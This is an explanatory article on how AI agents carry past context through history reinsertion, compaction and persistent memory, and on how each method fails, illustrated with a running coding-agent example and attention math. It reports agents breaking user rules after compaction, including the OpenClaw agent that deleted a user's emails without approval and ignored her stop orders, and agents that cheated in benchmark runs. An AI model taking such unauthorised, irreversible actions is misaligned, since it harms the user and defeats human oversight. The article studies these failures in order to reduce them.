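# Context-window history and persistent memory in AI agents: how each carries the past, how each fails, and how to test them

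## How an agent's past reaches its next decision

A language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. An AI agent runs such a model in a loop with ordinary software. The software sends the model a task, the model replies with an action, and the software carries out the action and sends back the result. This repeats until the task ends. Agents write code, plan trips and search the web, and what they should do next often depends on what happened before, such as which fix failed, what the user ruled out or where a file went. The model keeps none of this between calls. Unless someone changes its weights (the numbers set by training) or saves its internal state, the past can reach the next decision only as text that the software supplies.

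The usual method is history reinsertion, in which the software puts the text of earlier turns, or a summary of it, back into the model's input. The alternative is persistent memory, a store that outlasts one stretch of work and can influence later ones without being reinserted in full.

### What the model receives

The prompt is the input to one call to the model. It contains standing instructions, earlier turns and the new message, and the model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the agent needs something from outside, the model produces a tool call, which is output in a fixed format that the software uses to run a command or query a database. The software adds the result to the prompt for the next call. A session is a series of turns that share one growing prompt. When the session ends, that prompt is lost unless something saved it.

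The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can read in one call, including instructions, history and new input. Providers also count the model's output towards this limit. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the system prompt, every message, tool results, tool definitions and the new output all count towards the limit, which is one million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for its older ones. Caching an unchanged part of the prompt makes it cost less but doesn't free any room. The amount of text that fits in the window also depends on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5's tokenizer produces more tokens from the same words, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

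Model calls are stateless, so nothing carries over automatically from one to the next. OpenAI calls each text generation request "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation with every request. The same page says that developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves. The model therefore receives as its own past whatever text the caller puts in those messages.

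Both companies can also store the conversation on their servers. Anthropic's version, in beta since November 2026, lets the developer send only the new messages, and a thread expires five minutes after its last request. The model still receives the earlier conversation as input, and when a developer chains responses on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI bills all the earlier input tokens again. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth call has a prompt of 200,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together process about ten million.

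Inside the model, attention sets how much each token contributes to the next piece of output. In the design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced, the model scores each available token against what it is currently computing, converts the scores into weights, and takes a weighted sum. The weights are never negative and always add up to one, so each token receives a share of a fixed total. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that the model therefore cannot lower all the weights together, even when no token is very relevant. Any weight given to new text reduces the weight left for the text already there, which explains why length could matter even when everything fits in the context window. However, the model repeats this computation many times, in parallel and in successive layers, so a small weight in one place does not determine how much a sentence affects the answer.

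### Two arrangements

Suppose a coding agent works for the same team over many sessions. In the first session, the user tells it never to write to the production database, the live database that customers depend on. In the fourth, it learns that the test server has moved to a new address. At one point, it also runs only part of the test suite and wrongly notes that all tests pass. The prohibition stays valid indefinitely and seldom comes up, but breaking it even once could do serious damage. The server address comes up constantly, and it replaces an older address that is still in the transcripts of the first three sessions. The agent would do better without the note about the tests.

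He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, give a compact notation for how such items can reach a decision. Their benchmark, MemoryArena, strings together sessions that depend on one another, and agents that nearly max out older recall benchmarks do poorly on it. Within a single session the agent chooses from the whole history:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s,\ o_{1:t-1},\ a_{1:t-1})$$

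Here $s$ is the task, $a$ an action, $o$ an observation such as a tool result, and $\pi$ the policy, which in practice is the model with its prompt. The sign $\sim$ means the action is sampled from a probability distribution, so the same history can lead to different actions on different runs.

Across sessions the transcripts of finished work are no longer at hand, and a store $\mathcal{M}$, empty at the start, takes their place. In session $i$, with task $s_i$, let $c_{i,t}$ stand for the actions and observations before step $t$, and $c_i$ for the transcript of the finished session. Three things happen:

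$$m_{i,t} = \text{Retrieve}(\mathcal{M},\ s_i,\ c_{i,t})$$

$$a_{i,t} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_i,\ c_{i,t},\ m_{i,t})$$

$$\mathcal{M} \leftarrow \text{Update}(\mathcal{M},\ c_i)$$

At each step, Retrieve uses the task and the session so far to select content $m_{i,t}$ from the store. The policy then acts based on the current session and $m_{i,t}$. When the session ends, Update uses its transcript to revise the store.

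Suppose that in its fifth session the coding agent has to test a script that changes the layout of a database. Retrieve might well return the new address of the test server, because the task mentions testing. If it does not also return the prohibition, the prohibition cannot affect the agent's action, even if it is stored accurately. If an earlier session crashed before Update ran, there may be nothing to retrieve.

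A full transcript is a special case of the same scheme, in which Update appends each finished session to the store and Retrieve returns the entire store. Then $m_{i,t}$ is the text of sessions 1 to $i-1$, and the policy conditions on every action and observation since the beginning, as in the first arrangement but across all sessions. This is how He et al. define their long-context agents. In compaction, Update replaces part of the history with a shorter summary, and Retrieve returns everything left in the store. "History" and "memory" therefore differ in how much the two functions discard and on what grounds. The equations don't include the size of the context window, which a full transcript eventually exceeds.

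*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, uses nearly the same pair of functions but lets the update run at every step. Du insists that a well-designed system should summarise, remove duplicates, rank, resolve contradictions and sometimes delete, rather than only append. The survey also describes a feedback loop in which the agent's decisions determine what enters the store and the store shapes later decisions, so one bad write can do damage for many steps. The false note about the tests is one such write. An append-only store keeps it, and so does a selective store that has no way to check it.

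### The ideal: a belief state

How much of the past would a perfect memory keep? Decision theory has an answer, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought from operations research into AI. Their setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the world has a true state that the agent never sees directly and must infer from observations. The agent can replace its whole history $h_t$ with a belief state, the probability of each possible state given that history: $b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states the rule for keeping it current:

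$$b_t(s') = \eta\ \mathcal{O}(o_t \mid s', a_{t-1}) \sum_{s} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\ b_{t-1}(s)$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for what the last action may have changed, using the probability $\mathcal{T}$ gives each change. The factor $\mathcal{O}$ then raises the probability of states that made the new observation likely, and $\eta$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The belief state is a sufficient statistic of the history, so an agent that has it can choose just as well without rereading the transcript.

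In the test run example, with invented numbers, the agent starts with a 0.5 probability that the full suite would pass. The shortened run is certain to print a success message if the full suite would pass, and has a 0.25 probability of printing it otherwise. The run doesn't change the code, so the sum leaves the belief at 0.5. After the success message, the probability rises to $0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8$. A belief state would carry this 0.8 forward, but the sentence "all tests pass" omits the remaining 0.2 probability that the full suite would fail. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticizes existing memory systems in general for storing conclusions drawn from noisy observations as settled fact, losing the uncertainty when they write the memory.

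The hidden state can include rules as well as facts. He and colleagues say the agent has to infer and track constraints that users add along the way, and the ban on writing to production is one of these.

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that an agent whose window holds the full transcript still falls short of the ideal, even though the transcript contains everything the belief state needs. The model's output shifts with the order and wording of the transcript, so two histories that justify exactly the same beliefs can produce different actions. An agent acting on the belief state alone would treat them alike. *PABU* (2026) adds that conditioning on a growing transcript brings in irrelevant material, requires more computation and often leads to redundant actions.

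An agent that relies on a summary $m$ has a different problem, because its belief is $P(s \mid m)$ when it should be $P(s \mid h)$, based on the full history $h$. The two agree only if the summary kept everything in the history that bears on the state. If $m$ omits the prohibition, the agent cannot recover it by reasoning. He and colleagues interpret their agents' decline over successive sessions as "belief drift", a buildup of small errors in an implicit estimate, but the benchmark scores completed tasks and does not measure the agents' beliefs.

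The ideal also assumes more than a coding agent has. A POMDP fixes the possible states and the goals in advance, so there is a definite answer to what a summary must be sufficient for. Nobody in the first session knows what the user will ask for in the twentieth. A summary could be perfectly adequate for nineteen sessions of interface work and omit the one line about the production database. I would therefore

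 treat the belief state as a yardstick for memory systems, not as a design that anyone could build for open-ended work.

### Four ways for the past to fail

When an agent acts as though something in its past had not happened, or had happened differently, four questions help to locate the fault.

| Question about the item | Failure | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is it in the window? | Saturation: the history no longer fits, and the software drops or compresses part of it | A summary of the early sessions leaves out the prohibition |
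| Does the amount of other text weaken its effect? | Dilution | The agent obeys the prohibition in a short prompt and breaks it when the same line stands among 300,000 tokens of logs |
| Is it true? | Context poisoning: the model treats a false or faulty item as true, or imitates it, and makes further errors | Relying on the note about the tests, the agent declares the release ready |
| Does the agent act on it in proportion to its importance? | Loss of salience | The agent states the prohibition correctly when the user asks, then writes to production anyway |

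In both dilution and loss of salience, the agent breaks a rule that is in its prompt. A tester can tell them apart by cutting the surrounding text. If the agent then complies, the amount of text was the cause. If it still breaks the rule but can state it when asked, the rule has too little weight in its choices. Whether an item is true should be judged at the time the agent uses it. The old server address was correct in the first three sessions and became false when the server moved, even though the transcript stayed the same. An item can also be missing for reasons other than saturation, since a persistent memory may never have stored it or may have failed to retrieve it.

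Authors use these terms loosely. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) define "context poisoning" as the loss of accuracy from adding irrelevant text that leaves the right answer unchanged. This is dilution in the table. The term "attention saturation", used by He and colleagues, also refers to an overlong prompt that still fits in the context window. Anthropic uses "context rot" for the decline in accuracy and recall as the token count grows, while *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to a family of faults. A reader comparing results therefore has to check what the experimenters did to the prompt.

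That family comes from a list in Breunig's (2025) *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*. His "context poisoning" is an error that gets into the context and keeps coming up again, and it matches the failure of that name in the table. His "context confusion", in which superfluous material makes the response worse, is mostly dilution. In his example, a small Llama model failed a task when its prompt described 46 tools and succeeded with 19, although the longer prompt was well within the window.

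"Context distraction" fits less neatly. It describes a model that relies so heavily on a long context that it neglects what it learned in training. For example, an agent playing Pokémon began to repeat old actions once its history had grown well past 100,000 tokens. Length is the cause, as in dilution, but here the history influences the next action too much. If the repeated actions were mistakes, the case overlaps with poisoning by imitation.

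"Context clash" is a conflict between parts of the context. Breunig's evidence is an experiment in which a Microsoft and Salesforce team split single prompts into several messages, and scores fell by 39% on average. The model answered too early, its wrong answers stayed in the conversation, and it kept relying on them. Judged by whether the content is true, this is poisoning, and *Context Engineering* says that the early attempts "poisoned" the final reasoning. Breunig discusses the drop under clash but attributes it to confusion.

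Breunig's categories all concern material that is in the window, so they don't cover saturation. They also don't cover loss of salience, as when an agent recites the production rule and then breaks it even though its prompt is short, accurate and consistent.

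## Saturation: what is lost when the history outgrows the window

Once the history outgrows the window, a call fails unless the software drops or compresses part of the prompt. Zahn and Chana (2026) show in *Facts as First-Class Objects* that this limit is abrupt. They filled the prompt of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with invented drug measurements and asked for single values. The model answered almost every question correctly with up to 7,000 facts in the prompt, which took up 97.5% of its 200,000-token window. At 8,000 facts, the request failed before the model read anything.

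### How fast a window fills

Take an agent with a 200,000-token window, whose instructions and tool definitions occupy 20,000 tokens and whose history grows by 3,000 tokens a turn. The window is full after 60 turns. Since each call has to process everything again, the total by then, at one call per turn, is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{60} (20{,}000 + 3{,}000\,n) = 6{,}690{,}000$$

That is 6.7 million tokens of processing for 180,000 tokens of history.

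Prompt caching removes most of the repeated work. The provider stores the intermediate results for the unchanged beginning of a prompt and reuses them on the next call. In the example, the provider then computes each of the 200,000 tokens only once and charges a lower price for the other 6.49 million, which come from the cache. The window still fills at turn 60. Caching also makes editing the history more expensive, because a change near the beginning of the prompt makes the stored results unusable for everything after it.

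Most agents shorten their history before the window is full. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents usually start compressing when the window is 90 to 95% full. The agent in the example reaches 90% on turn 54.

### Dropping the oldest turns

The simplest response is a sliding window, which keeps the latest turns and discards the rest. Suppose the coding agent from the previous section carries its transcripts over from session to session. The ban on writing to the production database dates from the first session, so it is among the first things discarded, even though it stays valid longest. The new address of the test server, from the fourth session, stays in the window longer. The false note that all tests pass also stays as long as it is recent, because a sliding window discards turns by age alone.

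In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such instructions survive. They wrote 15 "side constraints", standing instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm", and placed each at the start of histories of about 100,000 tokens taken from chats, tool use and web research. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none of them. The same method kept 17.5% of the constraints that occurred naturally in coding agents' records, because some agents had repeated the constraint while working.

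### Clearing old tool results

Command output, file contents and search results take up much of an agent's history, and software can delete them without changing what the user and the agent wrote. Salle and colleagues built a version of this into OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. It replaces the output of old tool calls with a placeholder but keeps each call's name and arguments, along with roughly the latest 40,000 tokens of output. If 2,000 of the 3,000 tokens in each turn are tool output, the agent in the calculation above reaches turn 140 before its window is full.

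The prohibition survives word for word because the user typed it. The new server address also survives if the user supplied it, but if the agent found it in a configuration file, the agent has to open the file again. The note about the tests is worse than before, because the agent's sentence "all tests pass" remains but the output showing how few tests ran is gone. Only the old command, which named part of the suite, could still reveal the mistake.

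Clearing seems to do little harm to performance. In 2025, Lindenbauer and colleagues used a benchmark of real software bugs to compare it with summaries written by a language model. According to Salle and colleagues, clearing solved as many problems for less money. They add that those runs were much shorter than their own and that both methods kept the original task prompt, so neither could lose the rules of the task. In their longer runs, clearing combined with summaries scored about the same as summaries alone. Anthropic reported a 29% improvement from clearing on an internal search evaluation.

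### Compaction

Clearing tool results only delays the moment when the conversation itself fills the window. In compaction, the software asks the model to summarise its work so far, then starts a new prompt containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Anthropic's API can do both on the company's servers. Wang and colleagues, citing Anthropic's documentation, describe the aim of compaction as task continuity, which means keeping the objectives, the state of the work and the next steps.

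Compaction serves that aim well. Salle and colleagues had agents reproduce machine-learning papers, rebuild command-line programs and train small language models, forcing compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers when it compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or later. No other method beat the default summary, not even one that saved the whole transcript to a file for the agent to reopen. There were only two runs per task and three papers, so modest differences could have gone undetected.

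Salle and colleagues think their benchmarks make compaction look better than it is. The agents' code and results are on disk, where an agent can reread them after its history is gone, but a rule that the user typed once may exist only in that history. In the program-rebuilding task, the prompt contained three such rules: the agent must not copy the original program, use the internet or submit anything derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, even though the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist.

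They then looked at 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A summary of the coding agent's first five sessions would probably include the current task, the new server address and the fact that the tests were passing, but it might well leave out the ban on writing to production, which belongs to the last group.

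Wang and colleagues found far heavier losses, with only 17% of their constraints surviving on average. This is partly because the two teams counted different things. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions described the product itself, which a summary needs anyway, whereas Wang and colleagues tested only side constraints. They also stated each constraint once, at the start of a history that was often stitched together from separate conversations, and mostly used smaller open-weight models to write the summaries. The stronger GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the constraints, depending on the setting. I don't think either average tells a developer much about a particular agent, but both teams found that summaries often lose instructions about how to work.

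Lack of room in the summary doesn't explain the losses. When Wang and colleagues shortened the history to 10,000 tokens, retention in the tool-use setting rose to around 90%. The summaries stayed about as long as before, so those of the longer histories could have held the rule too.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether the model GLM-5.1 violates a rule because the summary omits it or because any long session weakens it. With the rule visible in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, the model never broke it. With a summary that omitted the rule, the model broke it in 60% of trials, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. The omission caused the violations, so this is a case of saturation rather than dilution.

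Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. Agents broke the rules in 7 to 13% of trials when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, whichever model was acting, and in 33 to 93% when a DeepSeek or Claude model wrote it. An agent may therefore appear obedient because its summariser is good, and switching to a cheaper summariser could change its behaviour. However, these tests used short histories and very short summaries. Violations rose from 7 to 28% as Chen cut the summary's word limit from 300 to 15, so a production system that allows longer summaries should have fewer violations.

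The effect of compaction also depends on the kind of rule. Across seven models, it raised violations of arbitrary company policies by 50 percentage points, but violations of safety norms that models tend to follow anyway rose by only 6. If the summary loses the ban on production writes, a model may still refuse to delete a production table because of those general norms, but they give it no reason to avoid a routine update that only this team forbids.

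Summaries don't cause every violation, though. In the program-rebuilding runs, the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule could even make an agent less likely to restate it in a summary.

### Why lost rules go unnoticed

A constraint missing from a summary is harder to notice than a missing fact. If the summary omits the test server's address, the next connection fails, and the agent looks the address up or asks for it. But an agent that has lost the rule against writing to production can do so without an error. No step of the work requires the rule, so the agent has no reason to look for it, and the user who gave it assumes it still holds.

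Zahn and Chana ran an experiment on each kind of loss. In the first, Claude summarised 2,000 of the drug measurements, cutting them from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. It then answered 8 of 20 questions about the originals correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other 12, so anyone who asked would have discovered the loss.

In the second, they scattered 20 project decisions through an 88-turn conversation. Each decision differed from what a developer would normally choose; for example, one set a retry limit of seven instead of three. Averaged over five repetitions, 91% of the decisions were intact after one round of compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three. The model used the usual defaults in place of the lost decisions and gave no sign that anything was missing. Its work would look sensible to a reviewer who didn't know about the original decisions.

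The direction of these results is more reliable than the numbers. A 3,000-character summary of 2,000 facts has one and a half characters for each, so it had to lose most of them, and the 40% that survived is if anything surprisingly high. When the same team repeated the test at a milder tenfold compression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nothing correctly. The 60% loss comes from a single run with 20 questions, and Zahn and Chana are proposing a rival to in-context memory, a database of separately stored facts called Knowledge Objects. The figures for project decisions come from more repetitions, but compressing a 23,000-character conversation 31-fold leaves only about 740 characters, while a real summary of several thousand tokens has much more space for 20 decisions.

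### Summaries of summaries

A long-running agent compacts its history many times. If the agent in the arithmetic reduces its history to 5,000 tokens whenever it reaches 90% of the window, it compacts about every 52 turns, or nine times in 500 turns. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a rule that drops out stays out unless someone states it again. Du calls the result summarisation drift. Each pass removes details that come up rarely, until the agent is working from a generic version of its past. In Du's illustration, which is not a measurement but is very close to the running example, an instruction never to call the production database survives the first pass and is gone by the third.

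In the program-rebuilding runs, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 of three at the first compaction to 1.93 at the tenth and 2.65 at the thirtieth. This doesn't fit a constant chance of survival. If a rule had the same chance $p$ of surviving each pass, it would survive $k$ passes with probability $p^k$; at $p = 0.9$, for example, 35% of the rules would remain after ten passes. At the loss rate of the first compaction, hardly any would have remained by the tenth. Presumably some rules are more likely to survive than others, and some summarisers preserve rules better, so the most vulnerable rules are lost early.

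The summarisers omit rules at different rates. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The later points in the series come from runs that compacted often, so a change in the mix of models may explain some of the apparent rise, but it can't explain all of it. If each model had omitted rules at a constant rate, an equal mix of the three would have lost about 1.7 rules at the first compaction, nearly twice the measured figure.

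Compacting a shorter history loses fewer rules each time, but compacting early means compacting more often. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions and say their experiment doesn't show which effect is larger over a whole session.

### The OpenClaw inbox

The best-known case outside the laboratory happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. She asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. Fortune (2026) quotes her post about watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox" anyway. In replies quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she explained that the routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.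 Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, she said, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

Her explanation is plausible, but the published exchange doesn't prove it. Afterwards she asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for her approval, and it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question restated the rule, so the answer doesn't show that the rule was in the prompt while the agent was deleting. If it was, this is a case of lost salience. The agent also kept deleting after she told it to stop, and a compaction that came before those orders could not have removed them.

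Wang and colleagues staged a similar situation with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. An agent reviewed an inbox under the same kind of instruction. Its history was compacted at 100,000 tokens, and it then received a scripted message such as "continue". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. By their counts, it did so in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary lacked the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summary kept it (8%). So the mechanism Yue described does exist, and it is not rare in this set-up.

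When the first message after compaction repeated the instruction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Chen got a stronger recovery by restoring the rule to the summary. One possible reason for the difference is that the summary can misdescribe the job, so that it conflicts with the repeated rule. In a session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the summary had turned "suggest deletions" into a task of deleting promotional mail and spam.

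### Keeping rules out of the summary

If the summariser may lose rules, the software can keep them elsewhere. Chen gave three models the same policies through different channels and then compacted the history. Violations did not rise when the policy was in the system message, which the software preserved. They rose by 50 points when the user had stated the policy in conversation, by 45 when it was a memory entry and by 33 when it was in a tool's output.

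The result for memory entries qualifies the common advice to keep rules in a memory file. A rule kept there is safe only if the software loads it again after each compaction. After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote her rule into MEMORY.md, and Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that the contents of this file effectively survive compaction. The file on disk does survive, but if an agent has read it into its conversation, that copy is ordinary history, which the next summary may omit.

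Wang and colleagues automated the idea. A small model reads each user message and copies any standing constraint into a separate list, which the software appends to every summary. The list captured 90 to 95% of the constraints. On questions with two possible answers, models chose the compliant one about 54% of the time with ordinary summaries, little better than guessing, and 93 to 96% of the time with the list. Because the small model reads only what users write, it would miss a policy that the agent found in a company document. The list is already a small persistent memory, with its own criteria for what to store.

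### Would a larger window solve this?

Windows have grown quickly, so saturation might be a temporary problem. Of the models that Salle and colleagues used, GPT-5.3-Codex has a window of 400,000 tokens and the other three have about a million. Windows of this size may well be enough for a job with a definite end. With compaction set to start at 380,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and both GPT models compacted only 0.7 to 2 times per run on average, on tasks that lasted hours. Many of those runs would never fill a million-token window.

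An agent that works for the same team for months will eventually fill even a larger window. With a million-token window, the agent in the arithmetic can run for 326 turns instead of 60, but by then it has processed about 166 million tokens, 25 times as many as in the 60-turn case. Caching would make most of those tokens cheaper. Zahn and Chana argue that even a ten-million-token window only delays the first compaction. They also expect the losses after that to depend on how strongly the summary compresses, not on the size of the window, though they didn't vary the window to check.

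A larger window keeps the prohibition in the prompt until the window fills, and this fully solves saturation until then. It does not fix the other three failures. The false note about the tests also stays in the prompt, nothing marks the prohibition as more important than the lines around it, and by turn 326 the prohibition is one sentence among nearly a million tokens.

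## Dilution: how added text weakens the use of what is still there

Even while the ban on writing to the production database is still in the prompt, the text that builds up around it can weaken its effect. This could happen in at least two ways: the added text could draw attention away from the ban, or it could put so much distance between the ban and the current step that the model connects the two poorly. The evidence for each comes from different experiments.

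### One relevant token among many

Each layer of a model runs the attention computation in several parallel copies, called heads. To turn its scores into weights, a head uses the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose one relevant token scores $D$ higher than each of $N$ other tokens, whose scores are all equal. Its weight is then

$$w = \frac{e^{D}}{e^{D} + N}$$

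The other tokens contribute $N$ to the denominator however irrelevant they are. With $D = 10$, the relevant token has more than half the weight until there are about 22,000 others. Solving for $D$ gives the advantage it needs to keep a weight $w$:

$$D = \ln N + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

| Other tokens | Weight when D = 10 | D needed for a weight of 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 12.3 |
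| 100,000 | 0.18 | 14.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 16.9 |

Each tenfold increase in text requires a further 2.3 points of advantage, but the head computes its scores with weights fixed in training, and nothing in standard attention raises $D$ because the prompt has grown.

In real prompts the other tokens differ in relevance, and a few that are similar to the relevant token can reduce its weight more than a great many irrelevant ones. Adding fifty tokens with an advantage of 8 to the prompt with 1,000 others lowers the relevant token's weight from 0.96 to 0.13, which is less than its weight among 100,000 irrelevant tokens. For the coding agent, fifty log lines that mention the production database could therefore draw more attention away from the ban than a long stretch of unrelated output.

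### Why the weights must spread out, and why that may not matter

Could training produce scores sharp enough for any length? Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that it cannot. If all scores lie between $m$ and $M$, a token's weight is largest when it scores $M$ and everything else scores $m$. With $n$ tokens in total, this gives

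$$w \le \frac{e^{M-m}}{n}$$

so every weight shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The scores do have such limits in a standard model. It has a finite vocabulary, and each layer either applies a continuous function to its inputs or averages them, so its outputs stay within a fixed range however long the prompt is. The theorem covers every head that reads the whole prompt.

The context length at which this matters depends on the spread $M - m$. Veličković and colleagues measured it in two of Google's small Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average spread in the smaller model was 5.7, and a head with that spread can give a single token at most 7% of its weight in a file of that length. But one head in the larger model had a spread of 32.7, enough to give a single token nearly all its weight among a million. By the theorem, even this head's weights must eventually disperse,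 though at lengths that no current window reaches.

They also trained a one-head model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. There were ten possible answers, so the last figure is close to chance.

But a small weight doesn't always change the output. The proof that errors must follow covers a one-head model like this one, and only once the weight is too small to be distinguished from zero in the computer's number format. With a spread of 10, that happens at about 2.8 million tokens in bfloat16, which is commonly used for language models, and at about 185 billion in the more precise 32-bit format. Large models also have many layers, and a later layer can amplify a small difference from an earlier one. Even 2% of the weight may still determine the answer if the other 98% adds up to something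 uninformative.

### What replaces the right document

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines what the rest of the weight contributes. The researchers built BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads a collection of documents and a question in one prompt, then outputs the four-digit code of the document that answers the question. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. For each of 400 questions, the full collection held one right document and 24 hard negatives, which resemble an answer but aren't the right one.

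One baseline was a dense retriever trained from the same base model. It turns each document into a vector separately and picks the one closest to the question's vector. Another was Gemini-3-flash, a commercial Google model, with no special training. The table gives Recall@1, the percentage of web search questions for which each system's top choice was correct.

| System | 500 documents | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
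|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 95.8 | 75.2 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| Dense retriever | 95.5 | 75.2 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 95.0 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 35.0 | 16.2 |

In BlockSearch, the model commits to the first digit of its answer at a particular layer. The right document's share of that layer's attention output fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.01 with 10,000, while the output as a whole shrank by only about a third. Most of what replaced it was the content of wrong documents, so the rest of the attention weight in this model carried plenty of information. The layer's outputs for different questions also became much more alike.

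The formula with equal competitors explains less than half of this fall. In the heads that do the retrieving, the odds of attention going to the right document fell by a factor of about 2,800. Having twenty times as many documents would account for a factor of 20. The remaining factor of about 140 came from a drop in the right document's score relative to the others.

That drop must come from a change in how the model represents the question. BlockSearch doesn't let the tokens of one document attend to another, so adding documents can't change how the model represents the right one. But earlier layers build the representation of the question by attending to the whole collection, and dilution in those layers has presumably already blurred it. This fits Veličković and colleagues' point that once attention spreads out in one layer, score differences in the next layer are smaller.

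Attention heads sometimes ranked the right document first even when the model failed to name it. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads ranked it first for 33% of the questions, but the model named it for only 18.8%. With 10,000 documents, at least one head ranked it first for only 8% of the questions.

### Making attention sharper or sparser

If dilution causes the collapse, counteracting it should restore recall. Gollapudi and colleagues tried length-aware scaling, which multiplies every score by $s \ln N$, where the model learns $s$ in training and $N$ is the number of documents. Treating each document as a single competitor, the right one's weight becomes

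$$w = \frac{1}{1 + N^{\,1 - sD}}$$

This no longer falls as $N$ grows, if $sD$ is greater than one. Scaling alone raised Recall@1 on the full web search collection from 0.2% to about 17%.

They also tried document-level sparse attention. Partway through the model, this method ranks the documents by attention score and hides all but the top 256 from later layers. It reached 18.8%, and the two methods combined reached 20.0%, compared with 20.2% for the dense retriever. Adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which lets a head leave some of its weight unused, reached only 2.5%.

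The recovery supports the diagnosis, though perhaps less clearly than it appears to. The shortlist removes competitors, but its 256 documents are also exactly the size of the training collections, so the later layers are back at a length they were trained on. With scaling alone, recall came close to that of the dense retriever even though the right document still received less than 2% of the attention in the retrieving heads, so a small weight can be enough.

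The dense retriever also gets worse as documents are added, because the test gets harder. It processes each document separately, so dilution can't be the cause. The 500-document collection contains all 400 right documents but only 100 of the 9,600 others, an average of 0.25 hard negatives per question. The full collection contains all 24 for each question.

Gemini-3-flash stays within four points of the dense retriever at every size. Gollapudi and colleagues take Gemini's decline as a sign that the collapse extends beyond their own model, but confusion between similar documents could explain nearly all of it. However, one might expect Gemini to tell similar documents apart better than a 0.6-billion-parameter retriever, so their similar scores could be hiding some dilution.

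A test built on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two documents, separates the two causes better. The dense retriever fell only from 99.0% to 79.5%, while BlockSearch fell from 97.0% to 0.5%. MSA-4B, which is about seven times larger and was trained for long contexts, still reached 75.5%. BlockSearch's near-total collapse therefore probably reflects, in large part, the use of a small model on collections 40 times larger than those it was trained on. Researchers can trace the failure from layer to layer in a model this small, which they can't do with Gemini through an API. But they can't use it to determine at what length a large model trained on very long prompts would begin to fail.

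Another approach replaces softmax itself. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) uses entmax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to tokens that score below a threshold, so adding such tokens takes no weight from the others. A small model with an adaptive version of entmax, trained on sequences of 64 tokens, scored 95.3% at 65,000 tokens on a synthetic task of looking up values by their keys.

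Any such cut can also remove something the model needs. BlockSearch's shortlist left out the right document for about 4% of the questions. The coding agent's ban is especially likely to be cut, because it may look irrelevant to a step that later turns out to touch the production database.

### When nothing competes

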